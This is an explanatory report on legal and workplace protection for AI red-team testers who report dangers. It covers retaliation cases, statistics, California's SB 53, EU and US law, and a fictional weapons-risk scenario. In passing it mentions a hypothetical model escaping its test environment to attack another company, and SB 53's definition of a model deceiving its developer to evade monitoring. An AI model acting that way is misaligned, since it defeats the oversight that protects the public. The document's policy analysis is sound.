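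Attaullah Baig led security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. He was not an AI tester, but his case began with a red-team exercise. According to the lawsuit he filed in September 2025, the exercise showed that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and could copy it without leaving a trace. He says that he warned senior managers, including Mark Zuckerberg, and that his performance reviews turned negative soon after his first warning. Meta dismissed him in February 2025.

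Meta says it dismissed him for poor performance and that several senior engineers had independently judged his work below expectations. It also says his claims distort what its security staff do, and points out that the Labor Department's workplace safety agency rejected his initial retaliation complaint. No court appears to have decided whether Meta retaliated.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI and not a tester, resigned in 2024. He risked losing equity he had already earned because he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of that equity at nearly $2 million.

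After press coverage in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. The company then released most former employees from such agreements. Kokotajlo kept his equity and now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts. The case is better evidence that OpenAI threatened to take equity than that it took any. But a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out, and nobody knows how many people signed the agreements.

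In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, whose team wrote the rules for what its products may do. She had opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT and, according to Sayidali and colleagues, raised concerns about child safety within weeks of her dismissal. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to anything she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. There has been no public ruling on either account.

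Sayidali and colleagues think the problem with Beiermeister's case is that almost nobody can prove retaliation, and that this alone discourages the people who remain. They are arguing for stronger legal protection, so they have a reason to stress this. But their reasoning doesn't depend on what happened to her. An employee who sees a critic leave and can't find out why may decide it's safer to keep quiet.

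### How often people who report wrongdoing suffer

These cases reached the press because something went wrong, so they can't show how often testers are punished for reporting problems. Nobody seems to have measured that for AI. Estimates from research on other kinds of wrongdoing vary widely, mostly because the researchers found the people they studied in different ways.

The best-known figure on retaliation comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, more than either auditors or the stock-market regulator. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was public, the employee claimed to have been fired, resigned under pressure or been given significantly different duties as a result.

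The sample contains only large frauds that became public, which threatened the company and often its executives, so the 82% figure isn't the chance that a tester who reports a flaw will suffer for it. The sample couldn't include an accountant who noticed a suspicious payment, told a manager and saw it corrected the next day. The percentage is also based on a small number of named people and on what they said about their employers.

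Publicity can greatly distort such a figure. Suppose 1,000 employees report a problem and 200 of them suffer for it. Half of those 200 go public, because they have lost their jobs and want to clear their names. Only 5% of the other 800 go public. A researcher who studies the public cases will find 100 people who suffered and 40 who didn't, and conclude that 71% of people who report problems suffer for it, when the true figure is 20%.

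*Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (Rothschild and Miethe, 1999) reports that 69% of the whistleblowers it studied lost their jobs or had to retire, and 64% received poor performance reviews. The study has a similar weakness, because the researchers found many of these people through routes that favour serious disputes, such as organisations that support whistleblowers. A person whose employer thanked them has little reason to contact one.

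Surveys of whole workforces avoid much of this problem. In *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, published results from a survey of government staff. About a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats. Testers at private companies may face a higher risk, because federal employees are harder to dismiss than most private-sector staff.

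Surveys of retaliation are also hard to interpret. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American organisation that studies workplace conduct, found that among US employees who had reported misconduct, 44% said in 2017 that they had suffered retaliation, and 79% said so in 2020. Managers' willingness to retaliate probably didn't almost double in three years. Changes in the questions, the respondents or working conditions during the pandemic may explain part of the rise. Respondents also have to judge their managers' motives, and someone who has just reported a problem may mistake an ordinary slight for retaliation.

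Some biases in these figures understate the danger. People who settled with their employer may have agreed to say nothing, and people who stayed silent because they feared punishment don't appear in any of the figures. For a tester whose name is on an unwelcome report, about a third is a more reasonable starting guess for the chance of punishment than four fifths. That is still high enough for a leader to plan for that risk before the first serious report.

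### Why outsiders can rarely tell

Timing is the evidence of retaliation that people notice first, but it is weak on its own. Suppose a company employs 200 safety staff, half of whom raise a serious concern in a given year, and it dismisses 4% of its safety staff each year for unrelated reasons. About four people will lose their jobs in the same year they raised a concern, and all of them may sincerely believe the company retaliated, even though it never has.

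An employer that wants to punish a tester can also wait for a real mistake. Testers handle secret findings, talk to outside experts, use many accounts and sometimes work under rules that change during a project, so most of them will eventually break a rule. If a company enforces a neglected rule only against its critics, that is retaliation even when the tester did break the rule.

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He has also said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't sent the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal. A copy of the document would help to show whether he leaked anything, but not whether the memo made his punishment harsher.

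The records that could settle such a dispute mostly belong to the employer:

| Question | Records that would help |
|---|---|
| Did the rule exist? | The policy as it stood that day, its earlier versions and evidence that staff had received it |
| Did the person break it? | The messages or files, and any approval from a manager |
| Did others do the same? | The penalties for similar violations over several years |
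| What came first? | Dated records of the concern, the start of the investigation and the first mention of dismissal |
| Who decided? | The names of the decision-makers, and whether the concern had criticised any of them |
| Had the work got worse? | Reviews and comments from before the concern |
| Could the person answer? | The written accusation and the reply |

In the OpenAI dispute, Wang's account is probably the easiest to check. Her requests to IT should have dates, the email system should show when she opened the message, and the executive should have her report of the accident. If those records support her, OpenAI could still argue that opening the email was only one of several violations, but it would then have to identify the others.

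Korbak's case depends on which instructions applied when he sent each message to METR. METR should have copies of much of what it received, so OpenAI doesn't hold all the evidence. NPR reports that METR declined to comment on the dismissals, which is understandable for an evaluator that needs the company's cooperation. In Balesni's case, a reviewer could compare the documents he shared with the originals and read what his managers had told him.

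The Signal chats may be harder to recover. Once messages have disappeared, they can't be used as evidence for or against anyone unless a participant kept a copy. Using disappearing messages at work is therefore risky for testers who expect to have to defend their conduct, even if they have nothing to hide.

The best evidence would probably be how OpenAI treated other employees for similar lapses. Its explanation would be much more believable if it had dismissed several people outside the safety teams, while the researchers' explanation would be much more believable if other employees had received only a reminder. The comparison can still mislead, because a senior employee with access to model designs may deserve a harsher penalty than a junior one with access to a meeting calendar.

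Courts can order companies to produce such records. But cases may take years, and many settle privately before a judge rules on what happened. The outcome also depends on which reports the law protects, and a firing can be unfair but legal.

### What a public dispute costs

Testers work with secrets, so few accusations can hurt them more than that of breaching trust. In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI used the three researchers' first names. A future employer who reads the statement can't inspect the evidence and may hire someone else to avoid the risk, even without believing the accusation. If the details are confidential, the researchers can't fully answer the accusation.

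Older research suggests that this fear is reasonable. In the study by Rothschild and Miethe, 64% of the whistleblowers said that employers in their field had blacklisted them. That figure probably overstates the risk, because the study is biased towards serious disputes and rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down.

Whistleblowers may fare better in AI safety than in corporate accounting. Outside evaluators, universities and government institutes need people who understand how the leading companies work, and some will see a public dispute as a sign of independence. Kokotajlo has had more public influence since he left OpenAI than before. But his case is a poor guide to what an unknown contractor can expect, since newspapers covered it and he risked his savings rather than next month's rent. Nonprofits and governments usually pay less than companies, and the field is small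 enough for a rumour to reach most possible employers.

Such disputes will probably hurt a company's recruitment first. A candidate for a safety job can't tell whether OpenAI's dismissals were fair, but can easily choose a company with no such dispute. According to Fortune (2024), about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had already left by August of that year, and senior figures such as Jan Leike and John Schulman joined its rival Anthropic. These departures had many causes, so they don't show how much the equity dispute hurt OpenAI. No public figures show whether fewer people have applied to OpenAI since October 2026.

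Staff who remain may become more cautious, which is harder for a company to notice. Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's view that people at OpenAI trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI already faced a "chilling effect". Korbak and colleagues fear that something similar is now happening to anyone who works with outside safety groups. They are hardly neutral, but the worry applies whether or not they did anything wrong. If employees don't know which conversation led to their colleagues' dismissal, they may avoid useful conversations along with forbidden ones. A red team's leader could look for this by comparing how many severe findings and disagreements testers recorded before and after a dismissal.

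Ignoring real leaks also does harm. Engineers who think testers leak will show them less, and product units will have a defensible reason to keep them away from unfinished models. Companies may also hesitate to give outside evaluators access. A company with good evidence of a serious leak shouldn't ignore it just because the suspect works on safety. But it should expect people to doubt its explanation, and explaining which rule the person broke will reassure the remaining staff more than saying the policy was clear.

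Leaders also face these disputes when they hire. An applicant who left another company after a public accusation shouldn't have to reveal secrets to prove their innocence. The interviewer can instead describe a hypothetical finding that a product manager wants to suppress, and ask whom the applicant would tell, what they would leave out and what they would write down. Asking every applicant the same questions keeps the test fair, and some who have never been accused may give worse answers.

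## What the law protects when a tester reports a danger

Most American laws that protect whistleblowers in private companies cover reports of lawbreaking, but many dangers an AI tester finds break no law. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face breach as an example. Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned a government agency beforehand that a model might escape its test environment and attack another company. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee from dismissal, because no statute clearly forbade the test.

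A protected disclosure is a report that the law protects because of who made it, who received it and what it was about. A tester has to meet all three conditions, so an accurate warning about a serious danger can be unprotected because the tester is a contractor or because the warning went to a newspaper. A tester who is dismissed for making a protected disclosure can bring a legal claim afterwards, but the protection doesn't stop the company from dismissing them.

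### Who and what California's SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Most of it requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety information, and a shorter part protects some of their staff. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

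In its January 2026 analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the legal think tank LawAI identified only two companies that publicly met the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. Bigger models have come out in the year since, so the list is probably longer now, though companies rarely publish how much computing they used. A company like Larch, which might build its bill-paying assistant on a rented model, almost certainly isn't on it.

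Within these companies, the strongest protection goes to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or property loss, and a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. A tester who measures whether a model can help build biological weapons should qualify, but one who checks an image generator for stereotypes probably doesn't. According to LawAI, a broad reading of the definition might cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would cover only staff who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading applies.

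A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. But the danger has to result from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of these ways:

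- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The law also doesn't cover dangers from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, so a tester who extracts a weapons recipe should check whether it's already in a textbook. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, and stays protected if that belief turns out to be wrong.

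Covered employees can also report violations of the rest of SB 53. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Frontier developers also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A tester will often find a violation easier to show than a catastrophic risk. If the company commits in its framework to a safeguard before release and then ships without it, the tester can report that without estimating how many people might die.

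### Where a Californian report can go

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside researchers, friends at other AI companies or the Office of Emergency Services, although members of the public can report incidents to that office. A tester who wants to warn of a danger when no law has been broken should therefore write to the Attorney General, who also runs a whistleblower hotline. The statute doesn't define "federal authority", so it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts.

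Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. Every frontier developer, large or not, must tell covered employees about their rights, either through a posted notice or through a yearly written notice that employees acknowledge.

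LawAI points out that SB 53 lets an employee use the anonymous channel in good faith, but bans retaliation only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the report. A tester who reports an honest hunch through the channel and loses their anonymity could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if a manager punishes them. Testers can reduce this risk by recording the evidence for a concern before they report it.

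### Proving retaliation

Retaliation is easier to prove under SB 53 than in an ordinary employment claim. The employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, though it need not be the only one. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons if the employee had reported nothing.

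Suppose a tester reports a weapons danger in March and emails a confidential file to the wrong person in May. The company dismisses her in June and cites the file. She then finds a message in which her manager complains that her report has "cost us the spring launch". That message may be enough to show that the report contributed to her dismissal. If it is, the company has to show clearly that it would have dismissed her over the file even if she had never reported the danger, and proving that she sent the file is not enough.

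This rule helps with the main difficulty in cases like the OpenAI dismissals, where an employer can point to a company policy that the employee may really have broken. But the tester still needs some evidence that the report contributed to the dismissal.

The court can also issue a temporary order, for instance to keep the tester in her job while the case continues. When deciding whether to issue one, it must consider whether the punishment will deter her colleagues from reporting dangers. The order stays in force during an appeal, though the company may still discipline her for unrelated conduct. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

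LawAI puts the state's penalty at up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, and doubts that it would deter a company with $500 million in revenue. An employee's claim for damages is likely to deter a company more, since a dismissed researcher may have lost shares worth far more than the fine.

### An illusion of protection or a useful start

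Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the law narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. An analysis for the California Legislature confirms that lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the bill's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

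Leaving out contractors matters a great deal for red teams, because AI companies often hire contractors for this work. LawAI thinks someone who has long worked full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are an employee. A chemist who joins for a single exercise would have little chance. Outside evaluators get no protection either, whether they report a danger themselves or help the government investigate one. Lau and colleagues describe two further laws that Newsom signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. A certificate doesn't by itself stop a developer from dropping an evaluator who has reported it.

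The threshold for a catastrophe is also unusually high. LawAI points out that a literal reading of the definition excludes a danger of 49 deaths. Hundreds of deaths might not qualify if they happened separately, for example if a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to one user after another. A cyberattack that a criminal carries out with a model's help falls outside the definition, however large, because a person is directing it. A tester can seldom calculate how many people a newly discovered flaw might hurt, and one who isn't sure the figure exceeds 50 may decide to say nothing.

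California's legislators had reasons to keep the law narrow. They wanted to cover the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies, and they faced organised opposition. The California Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among its opponents, while three other business associations opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. A bill that protected every contractor who reported any danger might not have passed.

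LawAI criticizes SB 53 but considers it a great improvement. Previously, California protected private employees only when they reported unlawful conduct, and few laws governed how AI developers managed catastrophic risk. Now any employee, covered or not, is protected when reporting that a developer has misled the public about that risk or ignored its own framework.

The law is a real help to testers who work on weapons or loss of control at a handful of companies, but it does very little for the much larger number who test for stereotypes, bad advice or leaks of private data. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of the reports received from covered employees. Until the first summary appears, outsiders can't tell whether anybody has used the law.

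### California's general law, New York and the RAISE Act

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It could protect a tester at Larch who reported that the company was hiding a data leak it had a legal duty to disclose. Like SB 53, it does not cover contractors.

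The general law applies even when reporting problems is part of a tester's job. SB 53's section on dangers has no such wording, so a company might argue that a severe finding was ordinary work and not a protected disclosure. A tester who means to raise a legal concern should write a separate message that describes the danger and the company's failure to deal with it.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law comes closer to what most testers need. It protects reports of lawbreaking and of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths or computing threshold. It covers former employees and individual contractors. Workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger and a reasonable fear that the employer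 will destroy evidence.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties, as amended, are due to start on 1 January 2027. Its publishing and reporting rules resemble those in SB 53, and it gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The act has no whistleblower section, but a developer that fails to report an incident as required violates the law, and section 740 protects a worker who reveals that violation.

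### Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires every member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. In principle, the directive doesn't cover a danger that breaches no rule, which is the same gap as in most of the United States. The gap is smaller in practice because the AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a tester can often describe an ignored danger as a breach. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without plainly violating it. However, some of the AI Act's duties don't apply yet, so companies can't yet breach them.

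The directive protects far more people than SB 53. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees, job applicants and former workers. It also covers colleagues and relatives whom an employer might punish in place of the person who reported. LawAI regrets that California has nothing similar, because in the Bay Area both members of a couple often work in AI.

Workers can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Companies with at least 50 workers generally need an internal channel, and must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The EU's AI Office also opened a reporting tool for the AI Act in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office's staff send questions back through an encrypted inbox. Someone who reports anonymously keeps the directive's protection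 if their employer later identifies them.

A European worker also has less to prove than a Californian one. Once the worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted for properly justified reasons. In California, the worker must first produce some evidence connecting the harm to the report.

Each country applies the directive through its own law, and some protect more than it requires. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers dangers to any individual's health or safety, even if no one has broken a rule. Britain has left the EU, but its 1998 law also covers such dangers, as well as breaches of legal obligations and attempts to conceal either. Ines, the invented British tester whose agent broke into a guesthouse's booking system, could probably rely on that law if Willow hid a breach it had a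 duty to report.

### What Congress is considering

No federal whistleblower law specifically covers private-sector AI workers. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of "substantial and specific" dangers, but only by federal employees. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would extend similar protection to workers at private AI companies.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect people who report an "AI violation", defined as a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI. According to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview*, workers could report internally or to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress.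 Remedies would include reinstatement and, as MeriTalk reports, twice the lost pay with interest, plus compensation for other harm.

LawAI supports the bill because a tester would no longer have to identify a broken law or a risk of 50 casualties to be protected. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2026), which campaigns for stronger protection, wants to remove the bill's words about a failure to respond appropriately. It considers them undefined and fears they could double what a whistleblower must prove, presumably because the tester would have to show both a danger and a poor response to it. The objection is strong for testers because they often know how dangerous a flaw is but not what executives did about it.

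LegisLetter's *S. 1792* describes the bill as covering current and former independent contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues attribute that coverage to a later version. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed that version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill. According to its announcement, the text draws on the committee's own June version and the version the House passed in July. The announcement doesn't mention AI whistleblowers. Anyone hoping to rely on the amendment would need to check that the text includes it and that the president has signed the bill. Grassley's separate bill was still in committee in the summer. Like every unfinished bill, it will expire when the current Congress ends in early January,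 and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A broader draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA), the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower section. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That could leave testers in some states worse off, since SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it. The result would depend on whether the final wording spared state employment protections. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft and introduced in the House in July, proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

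In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) says the Democrats' gains in the November elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but expects the patchwork of state laws to remain. A leader writing a policy for 2027 should assume there is no federal protection for AI testers and revise the policy if Congress creates it.

### When a safety problem is also an investor problem

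Some testers already have federal protection through securities law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, certain other kinds of fraud, or violations of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Attaullah Baig's lawsuit against Meta over WhatsApp's security relies on this law.

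The act covers companies whose shares are registered with the SEC or that must file regular reports with it, and the subsidiaries included in their consolidated accounts. Testers at Google, Microsoft and Meta therefore work for covered companies. In 2014 the Supreme Court extended the protection to employees of private firms that work for a listed company, which could help a tester at an outsourcing supplier.

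This part of the act may not yet cover an AI developer that has only recently begun to file documents with the SEC. A notice that the company has raised money privately doesn't bring it under this part of the act. On the usual reading, an application to sell shares to the public doesn't either while the SEC is still reviewing it. Once the registration takes effect, the company has to file regular reports and its employees are protected. A tester at such a company should ask a lawyer what the company's status is on the day the tester makes the report.

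Even at a listed company, the tester has to connect the danger to fraud or a violation of an SEC rule. If a tester has shown executives that a model can help someone make a weapon, and they then tell investors it can't, the connection is plausible. If they have said nothing misleading, a report of the same danger probably falls outside the act. An employee also has only 180 days from the retaliation, or from learning of it, to complain to the Labor Department.

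The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay only to people who have reported to the SEC, which excludes a tester who tells only a manager. When penalties exceed $1 million, the SEC can also pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects. A contractor can receive this award even if the law doesn't protect them from losing the contract.

### What a confidentiality agreement cannot forbid

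Nearly every tester signs a confidentiality agreement, which restricts sharing the company's information. Some also sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticising the company even when the criticism is true and uses nothing secret. Both kinds have limits that the document may not mention:

- **Reports under SB 53.** A frontier developer can't use a contract to prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, or to block reports of lawbreaking under California's general law.
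- **The SEC.** Nobody may obstruct a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, and threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as obstruction. This applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards.
- **Trade secrets.** Under a federal law of 2016, employees and contractors can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.
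- **Working conditions.** Federal labour law lets most private-sector employees discuss pay and working conditions with one another. It excludes supervisors, so the red team's leader may have less freedom than the testers.
- **European reports.** A contract can't waive the rights that the Whistleblower Directive gives.

The protection for disclosing trade secrets also covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. A contractor who sends the government a secret test result about a lawful but dangerous model may therefore have no immunity. The contractor should first describe the problem to a lawyer in general terms and let the lawyer decide what the agency needs to see.

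In most American states, a company can still sue a tester who gives confidential results to a newspaper, and it can often enforce a promise not to criticise it in public. Sayidali and colleagues observe that the law did little to help Daniel Kokotajlo keep his OpenAI shares. According to Capitol Releases, Senator Grassley has pressed OpenAI about its restrictive agreements, but a letter from a senator doesn't cancel them.

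These rules protect reports, but they don't entitle a tester to copy whatever they can access. A tester who downloads thousands of files to support one complaint gives the employer a reason for dismissal that is independent of the report, and courts have disagreed about how much a whistleblower may take.

### One finding, three testers

Aspen, a fictional company headquartered in California, is a large frontier developer whose shares aren't listed. In four of 50 attempts, its new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, including steps that no public source contains. Aspen plans to release the model in the United States and the EU in two weeks without adding safeguards. In its published framework, Aspen promises only to "consider" extra measures after such a result, so the release may not violate SB 53.

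Three testers have reproduced the finding. Priya is an employee in San Francisco who assesses weapons risks. Wes is a self-employed contractor in Texas. Aoife works in Dublin for Aspen's Irish subsidiary.

| Tester | To a manager | To a regulator | To a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya, San Francisco | Protected under SB 53 | Protected if she chooses the Attorney General or a federal authority | Not protected |
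| Wes, Texas | No clear protection | No clear protection | Not protected |
| Aoife, Dublin | Protected under Irish law | Protected under Irish law | Protected on certain conditions |

All three first tell their managers in writing. SB 53 covers Priya's report because her manager has authority over her and the test records give her reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Aoife can rely on the risk to people's health and doesn't have to show a breach or count possible victims. Irish law doesn't protect reports of problems that it is the worker's job to detect. This exclusion doesn't apply when the problem involves an act or omission by the employer, which here is Aspen's decision to release the model.

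Wes has almost no legal protection. Texas generally lets private employers dismiss people for any reason, and its courts' main exception is for employees fired solely for refusing to commit a crime. Wes isn't an employee, and Aspen can let his contract run out without explaining why. His best protection is the contract itself, if it leaves renewal to the red team's leader and permits reports to the authorities.

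A week later, nobody has answered, so Priya writes to California's Attorney General. She doesn't have to tell her manager first or wait for the internal investigation to end. If she wrote only to the Office of Emergency Services, Aspen could argue that SB 53 didn't protect the report.

Aoife can report to the responsible Irish authority or use the AI Office's tool. In a report to the AI Office, she would describe the release as a failure to reduce a systemic risk under the AI Act. Wes can use the same tool, because Aspen will sell the model in Europe, but if he lost his contract in Texas, he could hardly enforce European protections there. He should talk to a lawyer about trade secrets first, then report anonymously. Anonymity won't hide him well, though, because Aspen knows that only three people reproduced the finding.

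With the release four days away, each of them considers calling a journalist. SB 53 wouldn't protect Priya for that conversation, even though she had already written to the Attorney General. Aspen could dismiss her for breaking confidentiality and perhaps sue her. It could end Wes's contract for the same reason.

Aoife has a possible defence. The law protects a public disclosure if the authorities have failed to take appropriate action in time, usually three months, so she can't use that ground yet. But it also protects her if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. A weapons risk four days before release is a strong case, although an Irish court would judge it only after she had gone public. She should tell the journalist that the danger exists and that Aspen knows about it, but not share the prompts or the model's answers, since publishing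 them could cause the harm she wants to prevent.

Small changes to the facts would alter these results. If Aspen had promised in its framework to hold back any model that failed this test, the release would violate SB 53, and any Aspen employee in California could report it, including an accountant. Wes would also gain the federal immunity for trade secrets, though he could still lose his contract. If he did the same work in New York, state law would probably protect him even without that promise. If the finding were instead that the model gives harmful diet advice to people with eating disorders, Aoife could still report a danger to health, but Priya would have to find a law that Aspen had broken.

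## Handling a tester's report and setting rules for talking to outsiders

Aspen's three testers told their managers in writing that the model could help with a biological weapon, and a week later nobody had answered. Priya and Aoife may get compensation under the law if Aspen punishes them. But the release was two weeks away and SB 53 requires only monthly updates, so a company needs a faster procedure of its own. The red team's leader should get it approved before the first serious report, because people will distrust any rule the company writes during a dispute.

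A named executive answers most findings before release. This procedure is for testers who believe that process has failed, for instance because someone lowered a severity rating without evidence or released a system with a danger that nobody had signed off on.

### From the report to the answer

Whoever hears a report writes it down the same day, and the tester corrects the draft. Spoken reports are treated the same as written ones, and all of them go into a single register. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) points out that Boeing employees who had each seen safety hazards didn't know about one another, so they couldn't present the whole story together. Someone who reads the whole register can notice, for example, that testers on three products have complained about the same manager.

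The tester should get a written acknowledgement within two working days, the target OpenAI (2026) sets for misconduct reports in its Raising Concerns Policy. The acknowledgement should name the person handling the report, give a date for the answer and confirm that the tester may go to a regulator at any time. Some company lawyers will dislike having this in writing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that evidence of a known danger without an appropriate response may help to establish negligence in court. The company should therefore respond to the danger, and the same record will then show that it did.

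The handler must work outside the chain of managers that the tester is complaining about. A compliance officer who reports to the chief risk officer could handle a complaint about the head of a product unit. If the complaint is about the chief executive, the chair of the board's risk committee should handle it. The legal department is a poor choice because, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes, the same lawyers would have to defend the company. Its lawyers can advise the handler but shouldn't decide the complaint. The handler also needs an engineer from another product to try to reproduce the reported failure.

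Before the people named in the report hear about it, the IT department copies the tested build, the prompts, the logs, the history of the severity rating and the relevant messages. The tester shouldn't do the copying but needs to keep access to the model.

Ten working days is enough to answer most reports, but if the release is sooner, the handler has to answer before then. If they can't finish in time, the leader can use the temporary hold described in the team's mandate.

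The answer to a tester's report should explain what the company decided, who decided it, on what evidence and why. If the tester was mistaken, the handler should point to the result that shows it. Thanking the tester and assuring them that the company takes safety seriously is not enough. A tester who still disagrees can appeal once to the risk committee.

Outside testers need the same route. Nathan Labenz, who took part in OpenAI's red-teaming of GPT-4, thought the project was too small and of poor quality, and that the early safety measures didn't work. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalls asking friends in AI safety for advice, taking his concerns to OpenAI's board and then losing his place in the programme. This is only his side of the story, but a named handler would have given him somebody to approach before he turned to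 his friends or the board.

### A second look at decisions about the tester

Wilson and colleagues quote a survey response from an AI employee who expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A ban on dismissing people who report problems would do little to prevent such consequences. The company can instead require a second review of every negative decision about the tester for twelve months after the final answer to the report. This should cover poor ratings, smaller bonuses, transfers, lost access, exclusion from meetings and, for contractors, a refusal to renew.

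The second reviewer can't be someone whose pay, promotion or budget depends on the manager. The manager submits reasons and evidence, and the reviewer compares them with how the manager treated colleagues who did similar work. The manager's decision takes effect only once the reviewer agrees in writing. Nobody has tested how long this check should last. Twelve months normally includes one annual review and one round of bonuses, and a manager with a grudge could easily outwait a shorter one. OpenAI says it may ask people about retaliation 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes, but only for certain kinds of complaint.

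Some weak employees may file a report to gain a year of protection, as managers will object, but this delays a manager with good evidence by only a few days. The bigger danger is that managers stop honestly criticizing people who file reports. OpenAI addresses this by stating that retaliation "does not include honest feedback or performance management". Managers need that freedom, but a poor review is also one of the easiest ways to punish someone. A second reviewer can judge whether the feedback was honest, which OpenAI's definition leaves open.

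The company can't openly give this protection to someone who reported anonymously. In a small team, it could review negative decisions about every tester for the year, which also makes it harder to guess who reported.

### When a reporter has broken a rule

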